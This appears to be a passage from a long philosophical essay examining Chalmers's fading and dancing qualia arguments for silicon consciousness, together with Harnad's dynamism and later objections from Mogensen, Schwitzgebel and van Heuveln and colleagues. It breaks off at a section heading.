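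Harnad distinguishes formally mirroring a causal structure from physically instantiating it. A program mirrors the solar system because people can interpret its symbols as planets, but instantiating the solar system requires mass and motion. Similarly, a simulated furnace can heat only a simulated house, and even an exact simulation of a heart doesn't pump blood, whereas a synthetic heart does.

Harnad says nobody mistakes a simulation of planets for real ones, because anyone can see that the computer contains no moving planets. The brain is harder to judge. It produces behavior, has internal activity, and feels, but other people can observe only the first two. If a simulation of a brain lacked feeling, an outside observer couldn't tell.

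Harnad calls his alternative "dynamism", the view that some dynamical property, one that running the right program doesn't supply, may be essential to feeling. He distinguishes it from "neuralism", the view that the brain's particular biochemistry is essential. To use his furnace example, something in a house has to get hot to heat it, but that can be an electric element instead of burning wood. Requiring the brain's biochemistry is like requiring wood. Dynamism requires only the dynamical property, which corresponds to the heat, so it leaves room for a synthetic device that feels.

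Harnad expects the mechanism behind human abilities to be a hybrid of computation and dynamics. He guesses that the missing dynamics are at the sensory and motor surfaces and in the brain's internal maps, which preserve spatial shape, and that they might even include the shapes of molecules. He doesn't think they could be the dynamics of the computer's own hardware, which he considers irrelevant to cognition. He doesn't identify the property that feeling depends on, so an engineer can't yet use his view to determine which replacement parts would preserve it.

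Chalmers's paper replies to earlier versions of this objection by Harnad and the philosopher John Searle. Chalmers says a program on paper is a formal object, but a running computer has circuits and voltages that act on one another much as neurons do. A properly designed simulation has the same causal organization as the system it models, so it replicates every organizational invariant of that system and only simulates the other properties. A simulated hurricane isn't a hurricane, because a hurricane requires wind and air. Chalmers sees no comparably obvious reason why a mind should require a particular material.

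So the two agree about planets, hurricanes and hearts. Harnad takes the number of such cases as evidence against the organizational view of thought. In *Harnad responds*, a reply to a defender of that view, he lists movement, liquidity, charge, heat, flight and life, finds no reason to call any of them organizational, and asks why thought should be the exception.

But thought wouldn't be the only exception. A program that models a pocket calculator really does add 7 and 5, and a simulated game of chess is a game of chess. In his 2012 paper, Harnad mentions that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-color theorem in 1976, and he doesn't call the result a simulated proof. He could reply that adding and proving are operations on symbols, whereas a headache isn't obviously one. That is a fair reply, but it means the long list of physical examples can't settle the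 matter. Chalmers doesn't settle it either, because the lack of an obvious objection to a claim isn't evidence for it.

### Adding sensors and actuators

A heart simulation can keep real blood flowing if it controls a pump. Suppose a program models a heart that pumps 70 milliliters of blood per beat at 70 beats per minute, or 4.9 liters per minute. Running on a laptop alone, the program moves no blood. If the laptop is connected to a pressure sensor in a patient's blood vessel and to a motor that squeezes a pump, the program calculates when to squeeze, and 4.9 liters of real blood flow every minute. If the motor fails, the program may still calculate a flow of 4.9 liters per minute even though the blood has stopped flowing.

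A simulation with the right sensors and actuators can therefore do things that the simulation alone can't. The governor chip, likewise, only stores a number that represents the angle θ, but it physically moves a valve with its motor.

| Property | Program alone | Program with suitable sensors and actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Pumping blood | No | Yes |
| Regulating an engine's speed | No | Yes |
| Having balls that swing outward | No | No, if the only actuator moves the valve |
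| Digesting food | No | Only if the actuators break food down chemically |
| Adding two numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Feeling pain | Disputed | Disputed |

A device that replaces a single neuron belongs in the right-hand column because its transducers deliver real currents and chemicals to its neighbors. So the simulated planets are a better argument against a mind on an unconnected computer than against a person with one silicon neuron. But if feeling depends on something that happens inside neurons, the silicon neuron's correct outputs won't restore it, just as a motor on the valve doesn't bring back the swinging balls.

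The difference between the two columns also becomes less clear as the replaced region grows. Chalmers imagines replacing a brain's neurons with tiny demons that play the same causal roles. One demon then takes over the work of two neighbors, and the merging continues until a single demon keeps the whole pattern going by changing marks on paper. At first, each demon physically stimulates the neurons around it. By the last stage, nothing inside the system stimulates anything the way a neuron does, and the only sensors and actuators left are at the outer edge. Chalmers maintains that the experience survives because the organization does, and that the experience belongs to the whole system, not to the demon.

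Harnad doubts that a robot with real sensors and moving parts around a core that only computes could behave like a person. He calls this an empirical question, but thinks such a robot is as unlikely to work as a heart divided in the same way, because he believes most of what the brain does is sensing and moving, throughout the brain. Even if the robot behaved like a person for a lifetime, he would not accept this as proof that it felt anything.

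### Which of these experience resembles

If experience is like pumping, which neither Chalmers nor Harnad believes, it depends on a system's effects on its surroundings, and a part that produces the right outputs will preserve it. If it is like adding, as Chalmers holds, it survives as long as the system's organization does. If it is like digestion or the swinging of the balls, as Harnad thinks it may well be, it depends on physical processes that a device can lack while matching the original's organization and its effects on the surroundings.

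In the ordinary cases, we know the answer because we can check for the property separately from the outputs or organization that the replacement preserved. A flow meter shows whether blood is moving, and a chemist can test whether food has broken down. Our evidence for another person's pain is what they say and do, and their brain activity. A replacement that keeps all the outputs keeps every wince and report of pain, whether or not the pain is still there. Examining the brain would show that silicon had replaced some of the cells, but the two sides disagree about whether that matters.

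Harnad uses this point to object to Chalmers's argument about switching between two circuits. It also limits his own case, because it explains how experience could depend on dynamics, as heat does, without any outsider noticing its loss, but doesn't show that experience does depend on them. Harnad says he is claiming only that Chalmers hasn't ruled out a being that behaves exactly like a person and feels nothing, not that such a being is possible. To rule it out, Chalmers has to argue from the experience itself, and he begins with a person who is certainly conscious and replaces that person's neurons one at a time.

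## The fading qualia argument

Others had imagined chips replacing neurons one at a time before Chalmers did. In 1980 the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn put the idea to Searle, who had argued that running the right program isn't enough to give a machine a mind. Pylyshyn suggested that if chips with the same inputs and outputs gradually replaced Searle's brain cells, Searle would go on talking as before, but on Searle's own theory his words would at some point stop meaning anything. Tom Cuda built an argument on a similar series of replacements in 1985. Later in the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec popularized the idea with a story about a robot surgeon who moves a patient's mind into a computer, one thin layer of brain at a time.

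In a 1992 book, Searle considered three ways the operation might end. The chips might keep the patient's mind going just as the neurons had. The patient might stay conscious but slowly become paralyzed. Or the patient's experience might shrink to nothing while his behavior stayed the same. As it shrinks, doctors hold up a red object and ask him what it is. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice report a red object.

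Chalmers sets the paralysis aside because his claim covers only systems that keep their causal organization, and a brain that can no longer move the body has lost some of it. He thinks the silently horrified patient is close to impossible, because the horror would have nowhere to occur. The remaining neurons receive the same inputs as before and behave as they would have anyway, so they support ordinary thoughts about a red object, and Searle surely doesn't mean that the chips are horrified. The patient could be horrified only if beliefs could change without any change in how the brain worked, which would require a very strong form of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. So if experience did shrink during the operation, the patient would never find out, and Chalmers builds his argument around such a patient.

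### From a basketball fan to Robot

Chalmers published the argument in 1995 and again in a 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, calls it perhaps the strongest argument that consciousness doesn't require any particular material. It begins with a person at a basketball game who sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. The reasoning then goes as follows:

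1. Suppose that a silicon functional isomorph of this person could exist and have no experience at all. Call it Robot.
2. Then there could be a series of systems leading from the person to Robot. Each has one more chip and one less neuron than the system before it, and all of them are functional isomorphs of the person.
3. The person has vivid experiences and Robot has none, so somewhere in the series experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
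4. It is very unlikely to stop suddenly, because replacing one neuron would then wipe out a whole field of experience.
5. It is very unlikely to fade, because then someone in the middle of the series would be conscious, rational and attentive, but wrong about almost everything they were experiencing.
6. So the supposition is very probably false, and Robot is conscious too.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe. Where the original fan sees bright red, Joe might see a tepid pink. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as the mildest twinge. But Joe is a functional isomorph of the fan, so he exclaims over the bright red uniforms and complains about the noise and his head. He isn't lying, and if a belief is a state with a certain causal role, he also believes what he says. He couldn't discover his mistake by concentrating harder, because the fan would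 find nothing wrong by doing the same.

When experience fades in ordinary life, judgments or abilities change with it. Someone falling asleep doesn't go on judging that they are wide awake. A dog's color experience is presumably poorer than a person's, and the dog is also worse at telling colors apart. Joe, by contrast, can still distinguish fine differences between wavelengths of light, even though the experiences that should go with them have blurred together. Chalmers thinks we have good evidence against such a mismatch, since in every familiar case conscious beings can judge their experiences fairly accurately if they are rational and paying attention.

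Chalmers's claim is about what the laws of nature allow, so he doesn't need Joe to be logically impossible. A universe without relativity is logically possible too, but that is no evidence against Einstein. The conclusion is therefore only that Robot is very probably conscious. Someone can still deny it by accepting that a person like Joe could actually exist, or that consciousness could vanish suddenly, and Chalmers aims to show how implausible those options are.

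The series of small steps resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers replies that he doesn't assume one neuron can't make the difference between some experience and none. He allows that experience might in principle fade gradually, but objects to what people partway through the series would have to be like.

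### What each chip has to keep

Each chip in the series has to preserve the brain's causal organization at the level of single neurons, so that every remaining neuron receives the inputs it would have received without the replacement. This is a much stricter requirement than keeping the whole brain's output the same. The argument wouldn't apply to a computer that replaced the whole brain and moved the muscles correctly but worked in an entirely different way, because no series of isomorphs leads to it.

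Chalmers's reply to Searle also depends on this requirement. If a group of chips preserved only the patient's speech and movements, some of the remaining neurons might behave differently from before. The patient could then have new thoughts, including horrified ones, that the chips prevented him from voicing. Chalmers can rule out such thoughts only because every neuron or its replacement does what the original neuron would have done.

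The requirements for a replacement part change as the series goes on. The first chip needs transducers to exchange signals with all the living cells around it. When a second chip replaces a neighboring neuron, Chalmers replaces the transducers between the two chips with an ordinary digital link. Chemicals no longer pass between them, but the pattern of cause and effect is the same. Only the organization has to match inside the silicon region, although the physical outputs must still match at its edge. A critic who believes that experience depends on the chemistry between neurons would therefore object as soon as the second chip was in place.

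Whether a chip could do a neuron's job at all is a separate dispute. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, considers a strict silicon duplicate probably impossible because neurons depend on so much low-level chemistry. Chalmers replies that this would not refute his principle, which is only that *if* a system has the same organization, it has the same experience. Mogensen reads the principle the same way. This reading makes the principle less useful, because if only living tissue can do a neuron's job, the principle is compatible with every silicon device being unconscious.

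### Neither sudden nor faded

Mogensen mainly objects to the claim that experience must either stop suddenly or fade. He gives the example of a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers replace the metal with gold, in pieces too small to notice. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is a *bronze* statue, because nobody has settled how much gold a bronze statue can contain. But it still depicts Aristotle throughout, and the likeness never becomes fainter.

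He suggests that the same could be true of experience. Suppose an experience is a certain pattern of brain activity, as water is H₂O. The fan's vivid experience of the game is then one pattern spread across the whole brain, and no other pattern would be that experience. As the chips go in, the pattern stays the same, because the chips preserve the organization. Only its status as *brain* activity becomes unclear, because "brain" is a vague word and a half-silicon organ is a borderline case.

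| Neurons replaced | Is there a vivid experience of the game? | Is there a weaker or different experience? |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Yes | No |
| About half | Neither clearly yes nor clearly no | No |
| Nearly all | No | No |

Joe has either the fan's full experience or none, and the facts don't determine which. Nobody in this table sees a tepid pink. If borderline statements are neither true nor false, it is also not true of any neuron that experience was present before it was replaced and absent afterward.

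Mogensen makes this more exact with an existing theory of vagueness, on which a statement is truer the more of the acceptable definitions of "brain" make it true. Suppose these definitions set the maximum share of silicon in a brain at values spread evenly from 30 to 70 percent. "This person is having the vivid experience" is then completely true with 20 percent of the neurons replaced, half true with 50 percent replaced and false with 80 percent replaced. In this sense, experience declines gradually without ever becoming dim. Mogensen concedes that the theory has an odd consequence. Every definition puts the limit at *some* neuron, so "there is a neuron whose replacement ended the experience" is true, although it isn't true of any particular neuron.

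Joe will still insist that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen sees no problem in that, because Chalmers's evidence that self-judgments are accurate comes from people who are definitely conscious. We have no agreed examples of borderline conscious beings, so we haven't observed how well they judge their own condition.

Chalmers, like many philosophers, has the intuition that consciousness has no borderline cases. Mogensen replies that life developed from single cells to people in tiny steps, which makes a sharp line between conscious and unconscious life hard to believe. He adds that the intuition comes close to begging the question, because anyone who thinks experience is brain activity already has a reason to think its limits are vague.

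Chalmers could give a better answer by contrasting Joe with the statue. Once someone knows how much gold the statue contains, the only question left is whether to call it bronze, which is a decision about a word. Whether Joe's head hurts doesn't look like a decision about a word. Mogensen can reply that this seems so only to people who doubt that pain is brain activity. But if experience and brain activity are separate and connected by a law of nature, as Chalmers thinks, that law would contain a condition as vague as "enough of this is still a brain", and no known fundamental law contains anything like that. The objection is therefore a good defense for someone who identifies experience with brain activity, but it is less help to a critic who agrees with Chalmers that a law connects the two and wants that law to mention neurons.

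### Replacing the visual neurons first

The order of the replacements poses a problem for Mogensen's proposal. Suppose the surgeons first replace all the neurons that encode visual information and leave the others alone. If the person needs living neurons for experience, they would presumably still hear the crowd but see nothing, while describing the red uniforms in detail. They would then be as badly wrong about their own experience as Joe, and Chalmers's argument would apply again.

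Mogensen avoids this result with a second assumption, which he calls neural holism. The part of the pattern that encodes sound is conscious only because it belongs to an overall pattern of brain activity that ties everything together. If the overall pattern still counts as brain activity after the surgery, the patient has the whole original experience, sights included. If it doesn't, the patient has no experience at all. In a borderline case it is indeterminate which of these is true, but the patient never hears without seeing.

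People who lose their sight through damage to the visual cortex hear without seeing, but Mogensen can explain how they differ from the surgical patient. Their remaining brain activity forms a complete pattern that contains no visual information, whereas the surgical patient's pattern still contains it because the chips supply it.

Anyone who thinks silicon is the wrong material must then accept that the patient has vivid visual experience without a single living visual neuron, as long as the whole still counts as a brain. Chips can do everything that neurons do for sight, provided that enough neurons elsewhere are doing something else. This strange position is coherent, but it takes away much of the intuitive appeal of the claim that experience needs living cells.

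Mogensen supports neural holism with the more general view that parts of an experience, such as a sound or a pain, are conscious only as parts of everything the person is experiencing at the time. This would explain why a person's sights, sounds and pains at any one moment belong to a single experience. Chalmers accepts a version of this view, with some caveats, so he can't easily object to it. He could reject it by adopting a theory like the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's, on which local activity at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. But such activity may never reach the parts of the brain that produce reports, so even healthy people might have experiences they couldn't describe. That would weaken the evidence that conscious people judge their experiences accurately.

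Chalmers can avoid this objection, because holism about experience doesn't by itself imply holism about neurons. Mogensen infers the second from the first by identifying experiences with patterns of brain activity, an identification Chalmers rejects. But critics who accept it can still resist the fading qualia argument without believing in anyone like Joe, which is all Mogensen set out to show.

### A sudden end to experience

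Chalmers argues briefly against the possibility that experience stops all at once. Any stopping point, whether at 50 percent silicon or 25, would be arbitrary. If the surgeons replaced a neuron in smaller pieces, replacing just a few molecules would end experience. He also points out that in all known fundamental laws, one quantity depends on another continuously. And if a single neuron made the difference, a scientist could switch someone's experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth.

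Mogensen finds the blinking less bizarre than it sounds, because some researchers think that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them, and no one would be conscious during a gap to notice it. Chalmers could answer that a gap between frames would presumably come with some change in what the brain was doing, while the swap leaves all the brain's processing the same.

Mogensen also defends sudden loss directly, for philosophers who think vague words have exact limits that nobody can discover. On their view, one particular neuron makes the difference between a brain and something else. He asks us to imagine writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing less hard each time, until the pencil leaves no mark. The writing gets fainter, but every legible copy still describes the socks as bright yellow, until there is no sentence left to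 describe them.

In the same way, Joe's experience might degrade as a *vehicle*, the thing that carries the content, while the content stays the same. It would represent the uniforms as bright red until the last moment. Joe would then be right about the redness and miss only the poor condition of the experience itself, which is hard for people to notice anyway. When people try to attend to their experience of a blue sky, they mostly attend to the blue of the sky.

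Chalmers could point to a difference between the pencil marks and Joe's brain. Faint pencil marks stop being a sentence when nobody can make them out, so the cutoff depends on readers and their eyesight. The closest thing to a reader in Joe's brain is the set of processes that receive the visual signals and act on them. These processes respond in exactly the same way throughout the series, even after the experience is supposed to have ended, so they can't explain a cutoff the way readers do for the pencil marks.

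Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez defended sudden loss in 2024 with an equation instead, and Mogensen discusses it. Let *H* be the vividness of a person's experience and let *L* be a scaled measure of how many neurons are active, which falls as the chips go in. Then suppose that

d*H*/d*t* = *LH* + *H*³ − *H*⁵

Vividness settles at a level where the right-hand side is zero. When *L* is 0, a vivid experience settles at *H* = 1. As *L* falls to −0.25, that level drops to about 0.71. Below −0.25 the only level left is zero, so replacing one more neuron with a chip ends the experience. Putting that neuron back wouldn't restore it, because zero remains stable until *L* rises back to 0, so the experience wouldn't blink on and off.

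This is a counterexample to Chalmers's claim that nobody can get a discontinuity by combining continuous dependencies. The law is continuous, but two neighbors in the series settle at 0.71 and zero. It doesn't follow that experience works this way, and Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that it does. He also points out that *H* still passes through every value on its way down, at a speed we can't calculate from the equation without further assumptions.

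The mathematics makes that second point worse for them. The less *L* has dropped below −0.25, the slower the fall, and an overshoot a hundred times smaller makes the fall take nearly ten times as long. Replacing one neuron out of tens of billions causes only a tiny overshoot. In the model's own units of time, the person's experience would therefore fade very slowly after the last replacement, and throughout that period they would be in Joe's position, still reporting bright red uniforms.

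### Whether Joe could be wrong

Most other critics accept that experience might fade and deny that Joe is so implausible, since some real people are badly wrong about their own experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, have lost their sight through brain damage but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that these patients make up explanations and reason badly, while Joe reasons as well as anyone.

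According to Mogensen, the philosopher Ned Block objects that something is wrong with Joe, because his introspection gives completely false results. Chalmers counts Joe as healthy because everything in his head functions as it does in the fan's. Block thinks this begs the question, because whether matching functions are enough for a healthy mind is part of the dispute. Block is right about the word "healthy", but Chalmers's argument doesn't need it. Patients with Anton syndrome show other signs of impairment, whereas tests of Joe's memory, reasoning and attention would find none.

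In 2010 Schwitzgebel objected that ordinary people make mistakes as large as Joe's. Some people describe their experience as full of detail at every moment, including the feeling of their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the few things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a genuine disagreement, so at least one side is radically wrong. Checking may cause the error, because attending to one's feet might create the feeling.

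But these mistakes are mostly about things at the edge of attention, whereas Joe is wrong about a uniform he is staring at and a headache he is complaining about. In another post from 2025, Schwitzgebel writes that introspection can reliably reveal an intense headache or a bright red shape near the center of vision. His doubts there concern subtler matters, such as whether we experience what we aren't attending to. So the 2010 examples show that people make large introspective errors, but not that they make errors like Joe's.

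In *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, Schwitzgebel (2024) asks whom the argument is meant to persuade. Its audience is people who suspect that silicon can't support experience. They don't believe Robot, the all-silicon system, when it says that it sees vivid red. If they did, they wouldn't need the argument. The system one neuron short of Robot gives the same report, and they have no more reason to trust it. They can extend this distrust step by step toward the middle of the series, just as they can extend their trust in the original human fan from the other end. The thought experiment gives them no way to decide where trust should give way to distrust, so they have no particular reason to assume that Joe, who is in the middle, is a good judge of his own experience.

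Defining introspection as infallible doesn't help, because the audience would then ask whether Joe is introspecting at all or only doing whatever Robot does when it produces the same words.

Schwitzgebel also explains how the error could arise, using a simplified case in which a single region of living tissue handles introspection. This region queries the visual region at the back of the brain and forms a judgment from the signals that come back. Chips have replaced the visual region, and they are designed to return exactly the signals that the neurons would have. The introspecting region will therefore produce the judgment that there is a vivid experience of red whether or not there is one. Schwitzgebel doubts that real introspection is this tidy, but any process that relies on signals from the replaced tissue would have the same weakness. If Joe's experience had faded, we should therefore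 expect his report to be false.

Chalmers can point to a difference between Joe and Robot that Schwitzgebel's account plays down. If Robot has no experience, no one is mistaken when it produces false reports, and Chalmers finds it understandable that such a system might produce them. Joe is conscious by hypothesis, so the principle that conscious, rational people are good judges of their own experience applies to him and not to Robot. Someone could therefore consistently trust Joe's reports about his experience and doubt Robot's.

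The principle that conscious people judge their experiences well supports the fading qualia argument less than it seems to, because all the evidence for it comes from people whose brains consist entirely of living cells. That evidence equally supports the narrower principle that conscious people with ordinary brains judge their experiences well. Anyone who suspects that silicon makes a difference to experience has a reason to prefer the narrower version.

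Chalmers's best remaining answer is that the introspecting region in an ordinary brain also reacts to signals. If those signals would be the same without the experience, then our own introspection is accurate only because experience and signals happen to go together in neurons. Chalmers's principle makes this pairing a general law, while the critic needs a law that holds in one material and fails in another. Schwitzgebel grants that treating the fan, Joe and Robot alike is more elegant in some respects, but replies that his audience already suspects that nature may be inelegant on this point.

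This makes the argument weaker than Chalmers presents it. It gives a neutral person a reason, based on simplicity, to think that Robot is conscious, but it doesn't show that Joe's mistake would be incredible. Schwitzgebel doesn't reject the conclusion, but he prefers to argue that if the universe contains many species that behave in sophisticated ways, humans would be suspiciously lucky to be among the few made of the right material for consciousness.

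### If experience requires life

A critic can also deny that experience arises from physical organization. In the paper *Position*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) defend a view they call Biological Idealism, which treats experience as fundamental and the physical world as the way experience appears from outside. A conscious subject appears from outside as a living body that maintains itself. Bekkers and Ciaunica distinguish the felt quality of a moment, such as the redness of red, from the more basic process of living through events, which they think continues even in dreamless sleep. In their view, a machine that isn't alive lacks that basic process, so it can at best mimic a conscious subject.

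On this view, replacing the whole brain in Chalmers's series might not be enough to remove the subject. Surgeons who replace only the neurons leave the heart, lungs and gut alive, and the patient's body goes on maintaining itself. The replacements would have to continue through the rest of the body to reach a system that is clearly not alive.

Chalmers could then ask the same question about the longer series. His argument doesn't assume that everything is physical, and he leaves open whether the connection between brains and experience is a necessary truth or just a law of nature, like gravity. He asks only which physical systems come with experience. An idealist who takes life to be the physical sign of a subject has answered that question, but still has to say what happens to experience as chips replace the living cells. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is in Joe's position,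 and if it ends when a single cell is replaced, the idealist has to accept a sudden loss.

Idealists can also take Mogensen's way between the two, since "alive" is as vague as "brain". Bekkers and Ciaunica suggest another defense, that words like *consciousness* get their meaning from a shared biological life, so applying them to a machine is as empty as applying them to a rock with a painted smiley face. This defense is much less convincing for Joe, who learned those words as a living human and still has half his neurons.

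Someone can accept every step of Chalmers's argument and still think that Robot sees blue where the fan sees red. If red shifted gradually to blue along the series, every distinction between shades could survive, and bright colors could stay bright. Nobody in the series would be wrong in the way Joe is. To rule out this possibility, Chalmers imagines putting a neural circuit and its silicon copy in the same head, with a switch between them.

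## The dancing qualia argument

To rule out inverted qualia, Chalmers imagines taking two systems from the replacement series whose experiences differ and building both into one person's head, with a switch to change between them.

### Two circuits in one head

Suppose Chalmers is looking at a red apple, and his all-silicon functional isomorph would see the same apple as blue. If each step in the series replaces another 10 percent of his brain with chips, ten steps lead from Chalmers to the isomorph. Red and blue differ too much for all ten steps to be unnoticeable, so at least one step must change the experience enough that a person who had both experiences could tell them apart. Chalmers calls the system just after that step Bill. For simplicity, he treats himself as the system just before it and supposes that he sees red and Bill sees blue.

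Chalmers and Bill differ physically in one region, at most a tenth of the brain, where Chalmers has neurons and Bill has chips. Surgeons now copy Bill's chip circuit and install it in Chalmers's head as a backup, beside the neurons that do the same job. Both circuits receive signals from the rest of the brain, so both stay up to date, but a switch determines which of them sends signals back. Until someone flips the switch, the backup affects nothing. After the flip, Chalmers is physically just like Bill, apart from some disconnected neurons. Bill sees a blue apple, so Chalmers should now see one too. If someone keeps flipping the switch, his experience of the apple will "dance" between red and blue.

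Two of Chalmers's variations would answer the objection that the disconnected neurons, which still respond to the apple, might go on producing an experience of red. In one, the idle circuit loses its inputs as well as its outputs, and in the other, flipping the switch destroys the neurons.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that two functional isomorphs can have noticeably different experiences.
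2. Then two neighbors in the series have noticeably different experiences, although at most a tenth of their parts differ.
3. Flipping the switch turns one neighbor into the other, so the person's experience changes back and forth.
4. The two circuits do the same job, so the brain's causal organization develops exactly as it would have if nobody had touched the switch.
5. The person therefore doesn't flinch, hesitate, report a change or judge that one has occurred.
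6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying full attention could miss such a large change again and again.
7. So the supposition is very probably false.

Chalmers considers this argument harder to resist than the fading qualia argument. Joe, the half-silicon fan, is wrong about an unchanging condition, whereas the person in the dancing qualia case misses a sudden change in the middle of what they are looking at. The mismatch need not involve color. *Direct Reference and Dancing Qualia* describes a physical duplicate of its author. On one occasion, the duplicate complains of pain while having qualia that the author has only in moments of intense pleasure, and doesn't notice anything strange.

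Chalmers says the same construction works against absent qualia. If experience fades on the way to an unconscious isomorph, two neighboring systems in the series will differ noticeably in how vivid their experiences are, and the switch will make the person's experience of the apple go from vivid to tepid and back. This version is weaker against someone who thinks experience disappears all at once. The switch would then turn the person's whole experience off and on, and failing to notice a gap is less strange than staring at an apple and missing its change of color.

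### How much of the brain to swap

Chalmers keeps the swapped region small to avoid a problem about personal identity. If the switch replaced half the brain, one could reasonably say that it created a new person, and it would not be surprising if that person noticed no change. He thinks the region could perhaps be as large as 20 or 25 percent of the brain without raising this problem.

But the region can't be too small either. If each step replaced only 1 percent of the brain, a hundred steps would separate red from blue, and each might be too slight to notice. Even with steps of 25 percent, the argument can't exclude a very mild inversion, such as one between two dark reds four unnoticeable steps apart. Chalmers answers that color experience probably doesn't depend equally on every part of the brain. If it depends mostly on a small area of the visual cortex, surgeons could swap that area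 at once, and the full difference between the person and the isomorph would appear in one flip.

Chalmers admits some other gaps. A circuit from an isomorph that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't be used in the switch, although one from a version adjusted to the brain's speed could. The switch also can't test whether qualia depend on a person's distant past even when that past has left no physical trace, because the person's past is the same with either circuit. And colors at the edge of vision might change without anyone noticing. Chalmers finds none of these possibilities attractive. A critic who relied on the last one, for example, would have to say that the color at the edge of vision depends on what the brain is made of only until the person attends to it.

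### Whether noticing is functional

The argument depends on what counts as noticing something. In a passage that Harnad quotes, Chalmers says that noticing should be defined functionally, by what happens in a person's processing. If someone notices that an apple has turned blue, the discovery may draw their attention, enter their memory or make them speak. The switch leaves all this processing as it would have been, so on this definition no noticing can occur. Chalmers adds that noticing without a functional role would be "a thin event indeed". It couldn't change anything else in the person's mind, and the person couldn't mention it.

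Harnad objects that this makes the argument circular. The setup requires that nothing the person says or does can differ after the flip, so the person will report no change whether or not one has occurred. Suppose one circuit supports feeling and the other doesn't. The person will say "I am feeling" with either circuit, but this will be true only with the first. Harnad argues that Chalmers therefore can't exclude such a switch by assuming that no difference would show.

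Harnad also objects that Chalmers makes the difference in feeling "thin", when it could be as great as the difference between day and night. This is slightly inaccurate, because Chalmers calls the *noticing* thin and assumes that the difference in experience is large. Harnad's better reply is that noticing itself feels like something. If feeling depends on the brain's physical dynamics, a functional definition of noticing may leave out that feeling.

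The circularity charge is right about one of Chalmers's claims. Chalmers imagines having the operation himself and predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become more convinced than ever that causal organization determines qualia. He says this evidence would be hard to dispute seriously. But he would be certain to give that report whether or not his experience changed, so someone who gave odds of three to one against a change before the operation should give the same odds afterwards. A report of flickering colors would be informative mainly because it would show that the chip wasn't a faithful copy.

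The argument doesn't need the experiment because it rests on the principle that a rational, attentive person can notice a significant change in their experience. Any stronger principle has familiar exceptions. In studies of change blindness, people carry on a conversation without realizing that a different person has replaced their partner after a brief interruption. But someone told what to look for can usually spot such a change, whereas no hint would help the person with the switch notice theirs.

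Chalmers defends the principle by considering what would follow from rejecting it. The molecules in a brain change all the time while its cells keep functioning in the same way. If qualia depended on such molecular details, everyone's qualia might be dancing constantly, and nobody could rule this out by saying they would have noticed. He sees no principled reason why replacing neurons with silicon should change experience when replacing some molecules in a neuron doesn't, so he thinks the only principled place to draw the line is at causal organization.

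Harnad's "dynamism" holds that feeling may need some physical dynamics that a program doesn't supply. A pot of water stays hot when its molecules are replaced by equally energetic ones, but a program that models the pot isn't hot. A dynamical property can therefore persist through the constant turnover of molecules and still be lost when chips are swapped in. Someone who holds this view can trust that their own qualia are steady without accepting Chalmers's conclusion, but they still have to explain which dynamical property matters.

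### A change in experience and an experience of change

van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998), in *Let's Dance!*, make a different objection. They accept Chalmers's background assumptions, including his principle that experience and thought normally fit together, and they agree that it would be very implausible for one person to have dancing qualia without noticing. They deny that the switch produces such a person.

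In van Heuveln and colleagues' version, a man named Bob has a silicon duplicate of his visual cortex. They call his body and brain CarboBob when the original cortex is connected and SiliBob when the silicon one is. CarboBob sees a red apple and SiliBob sees a blue one. Flipping the switch from the original cortex to the silicon one therefore produces a change in experience, but it doesn't follow that either system has an *experience of change*. Van Heuveln and colleagues accuse Chalmers of equivocating between the two. They suspect that he pictures an inner viewer in the unchanged part of the brain who watches the colors arrive from one cortex and then the other, but that part of the brain can't see anything without a visual cortex.

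Van Heuveln and colleagues then argue that SiliBob couldn't experience a change. He would have to compare the blue apple with a memory of a red one. Chalmers thinks experiences accompany physical states without being physical states themselves, so the brain can't store past qualia. It can only store physical traces and use them to reconstruct an experience, and van Heuveln and colleagues think this reconstruction uses some of the same mechanisms in the visual cortex as seeing does. After the flip, those mechanisms are silicon, so when SiliBob recalls how the apple looked a second ago, he remembers a blue apple. If the switch moves back, CarboBob will remember a red one, and in both cases the remembered color matches the one he is seeing.

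This removes some of the strangeness of step 6, because there is no clash between Bob's present experience and his memory for him to ignore. If he is one person throughout, however, he is still wrong about how the apple looked a second ago, even though nothing in his memory or reasoning has malfunctioned. Chalmers could reply that this is the kind of gap between thought and experience that he finds incredible. The memory point explains how the mistake would come about, as Schwitzgebel's account of introspection did for Joe, but it doesn't show that anyone makes such a mistake.

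A critic can avoid attributing any mistake to Bob by counting CarboBob and SiliBob as two people who take turns using a body. Van Heuveln and colleagues mention this reading and say Chalmers gives no reason to reject it, but they advise against arguing over the number of people. They consider it reasonable to count people either by physical makeup, which gives two, or by organization, which gives one. They prefer to ask only whether the newly connected system experiences any change.

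They support their answer with a more extreme switch, which destroys Bob's whole brain and instantly creates a silicon copy. The new SiliBob would be the same if CarboBob had never existed, so he can't be experiencing a change from what CarboBob saw. They think the same is true when only the cortex changes. SiliBob is physically just as he would have been if the silicon cortex had always been connected, and in that case he would experience no change.

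Chalmers can accept all of this, since he also says that the person notices nothing. He finds it implausible that someone whose experience has just changed would fail to notice. He swaps only a small region so that it is natural to think the same person is there before and after. In the whole-brain version, one can say that SiliBob is new and has missed nothing. This is much harder to say when nine-tenths of the brain, including most of what the person uses to think and pay attention, has stayed in place. So the charge of equivocation succeeds against a reader who assumes that a change in experience must involve an experience of change, but to succeed against Chalmers it needs the further claim that swapping a small circuit can replace one subject with another.

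### Noise in the two circuits

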